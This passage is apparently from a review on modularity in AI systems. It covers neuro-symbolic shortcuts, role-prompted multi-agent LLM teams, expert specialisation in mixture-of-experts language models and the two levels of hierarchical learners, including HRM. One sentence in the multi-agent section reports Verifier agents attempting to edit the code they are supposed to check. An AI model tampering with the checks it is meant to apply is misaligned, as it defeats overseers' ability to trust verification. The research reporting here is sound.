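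More data may not help. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that even if the training set included every combination of green lights, red lights and pedestrians, the correct model and the one that confuses concepts would make identical predictions. The mistake would matter once another rule used the same concepts, such as a rule that lets ambulances pass red lights.

These shortcuts can also make the worse component look better. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares Scallop, which trains its recognition network together with the program, with a system that uses Google's Gemini model to identify the symbols. In one puzzle about family relationships, Gemini identified the facts correctly, but the limited program gave the wrong answer. Scallop produced the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son and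 reached the right answer. Most of Scallop's accuracy advantage came from such errors.

A faulty program can also give the right answer. *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied models that write a new program for each question about an image. Incorrect programs produced 33% of the correct answers. The team checked each program on newly generated test images with known answers, a method borrowed from software engineering. This reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%.

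### Agents with job titles

Developers now give job titles, such as planner or reviewer, to language-model agents that work in teams. These agents often run on the same model, and only the prompt gives each one its role, so they are not separate modules in the usual sense.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer on mathematics and science problems. The agents were following their roles, since the division of labour largely disappeared when all three received the same generic prompt instead. But the team's first submitted answer was no less accurate without the roles.

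The Reviewer mainly affected how often the team got feedback, which its title does not suggest. The team could submit an answer only with the Reviewer's approval, and only submitted answers received feedback from an evaluator that knew the solution. The Reviewer often withheld approval, so the team received less feedback and corrected fewer mistakes. In a follow-up on 400 problems with one model, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but forced a submission in every cycle. The share of failed first answers that the team eventually corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. More attempts help when the team can consult a reliable evaluator without penalty, so this result is not a general argument against cautious reviewers.

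An agent can give a good final answer without doing its job. For example, an editor who only counts votes will often make the same decision as one who weighs the arguments in four reviews. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore constructed cases where the two editors should disagree. In each case, three generic reviews of a real conference paper opposed the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review supported it. Across eight models with ordinary prompts, the agents followed the generic majority in 20% to 71% of cases.

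Some of this was probably real disagreement with the conference's decisions. Claude Opus 5 went against the real decision 20% of the time, no more often than when it read only the paper. GLM-5.3 did so 71% of the time, which was 47 percentage points more often than when it read only the paper.

How well the agents did also depended on the duty. Agents acting as judges repeated a planted factual error in only 2.9% of rulings. Agents acting as parliamentary committee chairs did worse at reporting the limits of the evidence. Depending on the model, they left out both of the witness's stated limitations for 20% to 65% of the witness claims they cited.

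Software can enforce some duties by controlling what each agent can do. *TeamBench* (2026) compares this with roles that exist only in prompts, and finds that prompt-only roles hide more attempts by the Verifier to edit the code it is supposed to check. But in one of its examples with enforced roles, the Verifier stayed within its permissions and still approved code that broke one of the Planner's constraints.

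### Training experts to match their names

Developers can also train modules to fit their names from the start. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) divided small language models into four experts called language, logic, social and world, after networks in the human brain. Another language model labelled each sentence in 3,055 worked examples with one of the four names, and each expert trained on the sentences with its name. The router then learned to choose among the experts, and the whole model then trained on 939,000 ordinary examples without the labels.

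Most of the specialisation remained. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics, while removing the social expert improved it slightly. Removing the language expert brought nearly every test down to chance. That expert is therefore necessary for language but not specific to it, much like the layer that takes in a robot's camera image.

The social expert matched its name less well. Performance on one set of social questions also fell when the world expert was removed. AlKhamissi and colleagues used tests adapted from brain research to find the neurons that responded most to each kind of material. The language and logic tests identified neurons mainly in the experts with those names, but the test for reasoning about other people's minds did not point to the social expert. That test used only 10 pairs of examples, compared with 240 for language, so the test itself may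 be at fault.

Names researchers give to experts after ordinary training are less dependable. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) identified six groups of experts in the language model Command A+ by the kinds of text the router sent them. They recorded each group's expected role before removing any group. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test, which required a group to matter much more for its own kind of text than for any other.

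## What do the experts in mixture-of-experts language models specialise in?

In most mixture-of-experts language models, nobody assigns the experts a job, and researchers disagree about what the experts specialise in. Some find experts for subjects such as law, while others find experts for prepositions and punctuation. The disagreement comes partly from how routing works and partly from what each study measures.

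### How the router chooses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds an update to that list. A mixture-of-experts layer has its own experts and its own router. The router multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W to give each expert a score, then turns the scores into probabilities:

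s = Wh,  pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the token. The layer's update is the weighted sum of their outputs:

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(h), summed over the top k experts.

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the update is 0.64E₁ + 0.24E₂. Some models rescale the chosen probabilities to sum to 1, which would make these weights 0.73 and 0.27. The model doesn't run experts 3 and 4 on this token, which is why such models need little compute for their size.

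These are the models that come up most often in this debate.

| Model | Experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 32 | 4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 64 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (DeepSeek) | 64, plus 2 always active | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 128 | 8 |

To prevent collapse, developers usually add a load-balancing penalty to the training objective:

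L = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ.

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average probability. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when all experts receive equal shares of the tokens, and n when every token goes to the same expert with certainty.

The penalty's effect depends on how much text these averages cover. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, point out that standard implementations calculate the penalty over only a few documents at a time to reduce communication between machines. If one of those documents is about chemistry, the penalty discourages the router from sending it all to a few chemistry experts. A large, varied batch avoids this problem because its other documents use the other experts.

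### Subjects or word types?

The OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 papers report that the models route texts on different subjects to different experts. The paper on Mixtral, an earlier model with only eight experts per layer, reports no obvious link between topic and expert, and concludes that routing follows syntax more closely.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. For each expert, they divided each source's share of the expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most ratios were close to 1.

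Both patterns may have the same cause. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router only multiplies by a matrix, so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores:

‖Wh₁ − Wh₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖h₁ − h₂‖.

‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. There is also a proof of a tighter bound that concentrates on the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The router therefore assigns tokens to experts according to whatever the hidden states represent. In early layers they mostly represent the token itself, and in later layers they depend more on context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Texts on different subjects also have different hidden states on average, which would explain why some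 experts are used more for particular subjects.

Tokens with very different hidden states can also get the same scores, so the tokens that reach an expert need not have anything in common.

Routing patterns can also depend on when researchers record them. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The patterns diverged once the model began to write its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the later layers were already preparing the start of the reply, which is much the same for every prompt.

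In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make one of the boldest claims against specialisation. They describe a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer that received up to 70% of the routing weight across nine subject areas of a multiple-choice exam. This claim calls for caution because they recorded routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same few words, so the format could explain why the same experts appeared in every subject.

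Disabling the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. Those experts are clearly important, but the team did not systematically compare them with random or equally busy experts, so the model may simply fail whenever a layer loses its most heavily used experts.

### Labelling experts by what they write

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that an expert performs a fine-grained operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX typesetting code, and is neither a subject specialist nor a simple token processor. They had already found that single neurons inside experts tend to represent fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in ordinary layers, and took this as a reason to try labelling whole experts.

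Their method starts by choosing which text to look at. Since a high router weight doesn't show that an expert contributes much, Herbst and colleagues measured the size of what the expert adds to the hidden state:

pᵢ(h) ‖Eᵢ(h)‖.

An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1 scores 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 10 scores 2. Each passage gets the score of its highest-scoring token, and each expert's 20 highest-scoring passages move to the next step.

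Next they applied the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the model's final matrix to show which next tokens the component makes more likely. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the 20 passages, with the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each peak, and it wrote one sentence describing what the expert does.

Herbst and colleagues checked each label by giving a separate run of Gemini 10 passages in which the expert was active and 10 in which other experts from the same layer were active, then asking it which passages fitted the label. They did this for hundreds of experts in OLMoE, Qwen3 and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

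Some labels are very specific. One early OLMoE expert continues chemical and biological words after endings such as "-amine". An ERNIE expert responds to "and" in phrases like "boots and the like". A Qwen3 expert deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran, and an OLMoE expert completes role-playing game rules, for example by linking "DR" to "Damage Reduction". A few experts are closer to subject specialists, such as an OLMoE expert for patents and legal citations.

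A label that fits the passages might still be wrong about what the expert contributes to the model's predictions. Herbst and colleagues therefore used Gemini to write new sentences from the label alone, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ran each sentence through OLMoE and calculated how much every expert in the layer added to the target's score. This technique, direct logit attribution, treats the score as a sum of contributions from the model's parts.

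One test covered 30 randomly chosen experts from three layers, with 20 sentences for each expert. In most cases the labelled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. In 80% of control cases, which used sentences written for other experts, the router did not select the labelled expert.

This only partly supports the labels. OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Attribution also doesn't remove the expert, so it can't show that the prediction would fail without that expert.

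Herbst and colleagues also looked for specialisation without labels. They grouped the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the tokens an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the divergence was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they interpreted as evidence that experts perform narrow operations. But splitting clusters can never lower the divergence, so part of the increase may come from the measure itself.

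### Labelling experts by what sends tokens to them

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert in a layer has to handle several narrow topics or patterns, which they call micro-domains, because text contains far more of these than the layer has experts. They propose that each expert takes a collection of unrelated micro-domains, which they call superposed specialisation. If experts instead specialise in broad subjects, one of them might take anatomy, diseases and surgery.

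Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. The first is that features can share neurons with little interference if they are rarely active together, and the same may be true of subjects that share an expert. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so an expert handling both would have to keep them apart. Anatomy and computer code rarely come up together, so one expert could hold a separate procedure for each. Lasy and colleagues argue this by analogy with neurons and do not test it directly.

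Their other reason is load balancing over a few documents at a time. If this spreads each document's tokens across the experts, every expert gets some medicine, some law and some code. This plausibly applies to OLMoE. Its training batches contained about 4 million tokens, but Wang, Bhagia and Min note that its balancing penalty covered only small portions of a batch. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also prove, for a simplified model, that balancing stops the router from using whatever the hidden states in a batch have in common. In a small batch, that could include the subject matter.

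RouterInterp uses a sparse autoencoder to find out what sends tokens to each expert. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features, and the two versions tested use 64 and 128 of them per token. The method then has four steps.

1. **Find the features that get the expert selected.** An expert's margin is its score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts:

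   mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ.

In the earlier example, expert 2 scores 1 and the second-highest score among the others is 0, so its margin is 1. Expert 3's margin is 0 − 1 = −1, so it isn't selected. RouterInterp estimates how much each feature adds to an expert's margin by multiplying the feature's activation by the margin's slope along the feature's direction. It averages the positive contributions over tokens that go to the expert and subtracts the average over tokens that don't. Each feature can belong to only one expert, and each expert keeps its top 45. For each feature, RouterInterp then collects passages where the feature is active and the expert is selected, and others where the feature is active but the expert isn't selected. Claude Sonnet 5 reads these passages, grouped by feature, and writes one description of the expert that keeps unrelated cases separate. To test the description, GPT-5.6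 Luna uses it to predict whether the expert was active in each of 100 new passages. The expert was active in 15 of them.

Here are the average F1 scores for RouterInterp and two alternatives.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

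The middle row uses Herbst and colleagues' labelling method. Simply giving a language model passages in which the router strongly favoured the expert scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so most of RouterInterp's advantage there comes from grouping the evidence by feature. But more than half of RouterInterp's positive predictions on that model were wrong. The automatic scorer seems reasonable. On 150 examples, it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

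Descriptions of what an expert specialises in can be odd. For example, one expert in gpt-oss-20b handles bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

To measure this variety, Lasy and colleagues took each expert's 20 most predictive features, described each feature in words, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, all 20 features would fall into one cluster. If the features were spread at random over 50 equal clusters, they would occupy

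50 × [1 − (49/50)²⁰] ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each in the deepest layer tested. The features are therefore quite mixed, but more closely related than a random selection.

Treating a single cluster as a domain is a strict standard, since a broad subject like medicine could easily occupy several of the 50 clusters. Assigning each feature to only one expert could also add variety, because two experts with related functions can't share their most useful features. The result is therefore strong evidence against each expert having one narrow domain, but weaker evidence against experts having a loose preference for some subjects.

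### Do the two studies conflict?

Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, while the same method averages 0.31 on OLMoE in the RouterInterp test. These scores are not directly comparable because the tests differ. Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative passages, so answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.67. The RouterInterp test used 15 positives and 85 negatives, so the same answers would give only 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also tested passages in which the expert was especially active, and their scorer accepted looser matches.

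The two studies also differ in that Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert writes when its output is largest, whereas RouterInterp describes everything that causes a token to be sent to the expert. OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so the average expert processes one token in eight. Closing LaTeX brackets accounts for far less of ordinary text than that, so the LaTeX expert probably receives many other tokens too, and may write little in response to them. "Closes LaTeX brackets" could then describe its strongest effect well without covering most of the tokens it processes.

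Unrelated inputs might also need the same operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need. If experts group tokens by processing, an expert's inputs would look unrelated even though it was doing one job. Their interference argument instead supports the view that one expert contains several separate procedures. Comparing an expert's strongest outputs with its outputs on the rest of its tokens would help distinguish these possibilities, but neither study does this.

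Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether a short label can describe a whole expert. Herbst and colleagues think it can, although they accept that experts are not perfectly single-purpose. In the RouterInterp test, 19% of their method's labels for OLMoE experts were so narrow that they scored zero. A short label can therefore be a poor guide to when the model will use an expert.

The mixture is clearer at the level of individual neurons. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by the size of their contributions, taking into account the router's weight for the expert. For each of nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, they selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model.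 Samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%, still well above the 6.25% expected by chance.

The specialised neurons were in experts that also processed other kinds of text, and they were unevenly spread. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for one group alone, and the router tended to favour those experts for that group. Routing can therefore depend on subject even though hardly any expert is used for only one subject.

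Format mattered as well as subject. Samples with the same content but different formats, such as multiple-choice questions and free text, shared only 35% of their top neurons on average, while samples that matched in both content and format shared more than 60%.

### Experts for particular languages

Languages provide some of the best evidence for specialised experts. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, studied routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the expert's total routing frequency across all languages. Exclusive experts were most common in early and late layers, while languages shared more experts in the middle layers. Related languages and languages with similar scripts tended to use the same experts.

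Chen and colleagues then stopped the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts and tested the model on mathematics problems in that language. These are the accuracies (in %) for five of the eight languages.

| Language | Nothing masked | Early layers masked | Middle layers masked | Late layers masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
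| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

Masking Swahili's experts in the early layers lowered accuracy by 48 points in Swahili but by an average of only 1.6 points in the other languages. For Bengali, the figures were 31.2 and 2.7 points. This looks like a double dissociation, although the effect on any one of the other languages could be larger than the average.

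The early and late experts seem to do different jobs. In one example with Chinese, masking the early experts left the model unable to understand the question, while masking the late ones made it mix languages in its answer.

Chen and colleagues found that well-resourced languages such as German and French have very few exclusive experts and rely mainly on shared ones. Swahili depends heavily on exclusive experts and has by far the lowest accuracy, so having more exclusive experts doesn't mean that a model performs better in a language.

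Counts of language experts also depend on how researchers combine layers. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares routing for Hebrew and English. In a Nemotron model with 128 experts per layer, it classes 18 as Hebrew-specific, 16 as English-specific and 94 as shared. In a Qwen model, 56% of experts have a preference for one of the languages. These figures come from averaging the preferences of experts with the same number across all layers, even though those experts have no special connection to each other. A Hebrew expert in one layer could cancel out an English expert with the same number in another, so the shared group may be much too large.

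### Very small experts

An expert in a large model contains many neurons and can do many things at once. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, made experts so small that each has one direction to read from and one to write to:

E(h) = u · SiLU(v · h).

The vector v determines what the expert responds to, u is what it outputs, and SiLU is a smooth function that mostly blocks negative values. The main models had about 80 million parameters, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers and four chosen at a time.

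Each expert can write in only one direction, so the logit lens can show which words it promotes. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals. Ternovtsii and Bilak looked at the top 10 words for each of the 8,192 experts and judged about 15% to be clear specialists. Another 8% respond to one kind of token and promote another, such as endings for verb stems, and 12% mostly absorb very common tokens and formatting fragments. The remaining 65% were moderately mixed. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the experts have a single meaning "by construction", since one direction can still promote several unrelated words.

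They also blocked some of the clear specialists. Blocking a time expert cut the probability of time words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking a geography expert cut the probability of geographical words by 23%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because only four of the 1,024 experts were active at once, so a random expert would almost never have been in use. Blocking two other experts, one for numbers and one for linking words such as "moreover", made almost no difference because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

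Ternovtsii and Bilak got clearer evidence by rewriting an expert. When they replaced the geography expert's output vector, the probability of geographical words fell by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts. They also pushed the router towards the time expert, which raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%, even though some prompts, such as "The recipe calls for", had nothing to do with time.

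### Training experts for whole subjects

One way to get experts in broad subjects is to train each expert separately on a chosen domain and then combine them into one model, as in Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025). Developers then set the division of labour themselves when they divide the data. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes BAR, a method that applies this approach to the later stages of training. BAR starts from a finished model without experts and trains a new expert for each domain, using only the stages that the domain needs. Developers can then replace one expert without retraining the others.

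Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO to develop subject experts without subject labels. It relies on most documents covering a single subject. During training, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document and selects the d experts with the highest averages. It must then choose each token's experts from this pool. The value of d varies at random between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of different sizes. The balancing penalty covers many documents at once so that it doesn't conflict with limiting each document to its pool.

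EMO and a standard model with the same architecture were both trained on a trillion tokens. Each had 128 experts per layer, including one that was always active. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly lower than the standard model on four of five groups of tests, by at most 1.9 points, and slightly higher on the fifth.

The models differed much more when Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the experts that the router used most for a subject and removed the rest. With 32 experts left, EMO lost about 1 point of accuracy and the standard model lost more than 10. With 16 left, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. This directly tests whether a group of experts is enough for a subject, and only EMO came close to passing.

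The routing patterns fit this result. Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by the experts the router favoured for them, and used Claude Code to describe the groups. In the standard model, the groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they included health, news reporting, and US politics and elections, though the early layers showed little sign of grouping by subject.

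The standard model apparently also balanced expert use over many documents, yet it still sorted tokens largely by word type. So small-batch balancing can't be the whole reason ordinary training fails to produce subject experts. In EMO, the shared pool directly pushed the router to send a document's tokens to the same group of experts.

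## What does each level of a hierarchical learner do?

The levels of a hierarchical learner differ from the start, unlike the experts in a language model, which work side by side and take on different jobs only through training. The upper level makes fewer decisions, and the lower level acts between them. Their roles still depend on what each level learns in training, so the labels "planner" and "worker" may not fit.

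### What researchers can log

Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers first developed two-level agents to improve performance, but 12 of the survey's 20 works on hierarchical policies focus on interpretability.

The standard formal definition of an option comes from Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, who published it in 1999. An option ω has three parts:

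- I_ω, the set of situations in which it can start
- π_ω(a | s), the probability that it takes action a in situation s
- β_ω(s), the probability that it stops in situation s

The upper level picks an option, the option acts until it stops, and the upper level picks again. If β, the option's probability of stopping at each step, is the same in every situation, the option runs for 1/β steps on average, or 50 steps when β is 0.02.

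In a manager-worker system, the upper level sets a subgoal g instead. These systems are also known as feudal, after a 1993 design by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. The worker earns its own reward for reaching the subgoal, often something like

r = −‖s′ − g‖,

where s′ is the situation it ends up in. If the manager sends the warehouse robot to the wrong shelf, the worker still gets full reward for arriving there. Only the manager loses out.

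Researchers can log which option is running and when it stops, or which subgoal the manager set and how close the worker came to it. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that people can follow skills such as "reach the stairs" much more easily than the forces on a robot's joints. But learned options have numbers instead of names, and a learned subgoal may be a list of values with no obvious meaning.

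A log also can't show that the worker followed the manager's subgoal. Suppose the manager sets shelf 4 as the subgoal and the robot drives there. The worker may have learned to go to shelf 4 whatever the subgoal is, because most parcels are on it. Researchers can test this by changing the subgoal halfway through the drive and checking whether the robot changes course.

### Why learned options degenerate

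The options an agent learns for itself often stop being useful units. These invented logs illustrate this with a robot that has three options and a 300-step task.

| | Average run | Share of steps for options 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful options | 30 steps | 40%, 35%, 25% |
| Options that have shrunk | 1.1 steps | 40%, 35%, 25% |
| One option has taken over | 300 steps | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The first two rows have identical shares, so researchers need to know how long each run lasts as well as how often each option is active.

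Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup encountered shrinking options in *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2017). Their method learns the options' policies and stopping rules from the task's reward alone. It changes the probability of stopping in proportion to

−[Q(s, ω) − V(s)].

Q(s, ω) is the reward the agent expects if it continues its current option, and V(s) is the reward it expects if the upper level chooses again. If the upper level always picks the best option, V(s) equals the highest Q, so the bracket can never be positive. Training then makes stopping the current option more likely whenever another option looks even slightly better, and never makes it less likely.

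For example, if the current option is worth 9.9 and another is worth 10.0, the bracket is −0.1 and the probability of stopping rises. Bacon, Harb and Precup added a small margin to the bracket to make stopping less likely. With a margin of 0.2, the bracket becomes +0.1 and the agent tends to stay with its option. In a 2018 follow-up, Harb and colleagues treated the margin as a deliberation cost, a penalty the agent receives each time it chooses a new option.

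A margin larger than any gain from switching causes the opposite failure, in which the first option runs until the task ends. One option can also take over without any margin. As Klissarov and colleagues note, an agent can always represent the best policy with single actions, so one sufficiently flexible option could learn the whole task. The option the agent uses most also gets the most practice, much like the favoured module in a collapsing mixture of experts.

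The length of an option therefore partly reflects a setting the designers chose. Options that last 30 steps are not good evidence that the task has natural parts of that length.

### Where the gains come from

Klissarov and colleagues list several ways that levels can help an agent learn. The agent makes fewer high-level decisions than actions, so it is easier to work out which decision led to a reward. The agent can also reuse a skill in a new task, or plan with a few long steps instead of many short ones.

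Levels can also improve exploration, because an agent that commits to one behaviour for several steps travels further. A robot that moves left or right at random on each of 100 steps typically ends up about √100 = 10 steps from where it began. If it keeps each choice for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 10 × √10 ≈ 32 steps away.

Ofir Nachum and colleagues tried to separate these benefits in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), using simulated tasks of movement, navigation and object manipulation. They attributed most of the gains from hierarchy to better exploration. Agents with simpler exploration methods and no hierarchy performed about as well as hierarchical agents. One of these methods switched at random between several ordinary policies, following each for a number of steps.

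So an agent can benefit from having two levels even if it hasn't divided the task into meaningful parts. This doesn't rule out the other benefits, since experiments on one task at a time can't show whether skills transfer to the next. In a later overview, Klissarov and colleagues still count transfer and easier credit assignment among the main benefits, but they also warn that a hierarchy that suits the task badly can slow learning or make exploration worse.

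### A planner and a worker?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, applied the two-level idea to puzzles. Their model, HRM, has 27 million parameters and learns from puzzles with known solutions. They tested it mainly on very hard Sudokus, finding shortest paths through 30 × 30 mazes, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark that requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

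HRM has a fast state z_L and a slow state z_H. Each contains 512 numbers for every cell of the puzzle. Two modules with separate parameters update them:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once every T steps.

Here x represents the puzzle. The standard version has T = 2 and updates z_H twice per round, so each round has four fast updates and two slow ones. After each round, an output layer converts z_H into an answer. The model runs up to 16 rounds, and each new round starts from the final states of the previous one.

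Wang and colleagues describe the high-level module as a slow, abstract planner and the low-level module as a fast worker that handles details. They say the worker settles on a result, the planner updates its strategy, and the worker restarts. But the equations don't clear the worker's state, z_L, when the planner updates. The worker continues from its previous z_L, using the planner's new state, z_H. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) also questions whether the worker settles, since the original paper's plots show z_L still changing after many more updates than the standard version performs.

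As evidence that the levels differ, Wang and colleagues measured how many dimensions each state effectively uses. Their measure, the participation ratio, is

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. If three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates. Over 100 Sudokus, the ratio was 89.95 for z_H and 30.22 for z_L. In an untrained copy it was 40.75 and 42.09, so training had created the difference.

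Wang and colleagues compare this to the mouse brain, where higher areas also have higher-dimensional activity, but they call the evidence correlational. The evidence doesn't show that z_H contains a plan, because z_H would also vary a lot from one Sudoku to the next if it contained only the current answer.

Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets z_H as the current answer and z_L as the working notes. In a Sudoku example, decoding z_H gives a sensible solution, but decoding z_L doesn't. Training encourages this arrangement by scoring the answer decoded from z_H after every round. Jolicoeur-Martineau built on this idea in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps both states but updates them with a single shared network. The network receives the puzzle x only when updating z_L, which distinguishes the two jobs.

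### Changing one state at a time

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested what the two states do by interfering with them while the released HRM models solved puzzles. They zeroed a state, froze it, or replaced it with the same state from another puzzle.

The Sudoku score was the share of cells with the right digit, and the maze score was how often the model drew a valid path from start to goal. Without interference, the scores were about 80% for Sudoku and a little over 90% for mazes. The changes below are in percentage points.

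| Intervention | Sudoku, z_H | Sudoku, z_L | Maze, z_H | Maze, z_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroed in every round | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zeroed in the last round only | −26.0 | −1.0 at most | −38.5 | −4.5 at most |
| Replaced in the fifth round | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Replaced in the last round | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

**Sudoku.** The replacement results strongly suggest that z_H holds the evolving solution. Replacing z_H with another puzzle's z_H in the last round reduced accuracy from 78.3% to 11.6%, close to the 11.1% expected from guessing one of nine digits. The swap did more than disrupt the model, because the output moved towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits.

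The freezing results are consistent with this. Freezing z_H near the start lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing it from the fifth round onwards lowered it by only 2.0, so most of the useful changes had already happened by then. Freezing z_L made almost no difference. Rodrigues and Kang also moved z_H between rounds of the same puzzle. Inserting a later z_H into the third round raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while inserting an earlier one near the end lowered it by up to 0.6.

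The zeroing results are harder to interpret. Zeroing z_L in any single round had almost no effect, but zeroing it in every round hurt performance exactly as much as zeroing z_H. The model can probably rebuild z_L quickly from z_H and the puzzle, but it still needs z_L to improve the answer. Zeroing z_H only in the last round hurt performance more than zeroing it in all 16. Zeroing therefore seems to do more than remove information, perhaps because it creates a mismatch between the model's two states that rarely occurs in ordinary use.

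z_H also changed differently in solved and unsolved Sudokus. In solved puzzles, the size of its updates fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 as the state settled, while in unsolved ones the state kept moving around. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, had already studied how the state moves from round to round, treating each round as one combined update of both levels. Rodrigues and Kang summarise Ren and Liu's view as being that HRM makes structured guesses.

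On mazes, the share of valid paths rose from 24.7% after the first round to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. Because the model found most paths this early, freezing either state had little effect.

Replacing z_L or z_H in mazes gave nearly the opposite result from Sudoku. Swapping in another maze's z_L reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth round onwards, leaving 36% to 49% of paths valid. Swapping in another maze's z_H had little effect until the last round. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that z_L carries the intermediate path, while z_H matters most when the model produces its answer.

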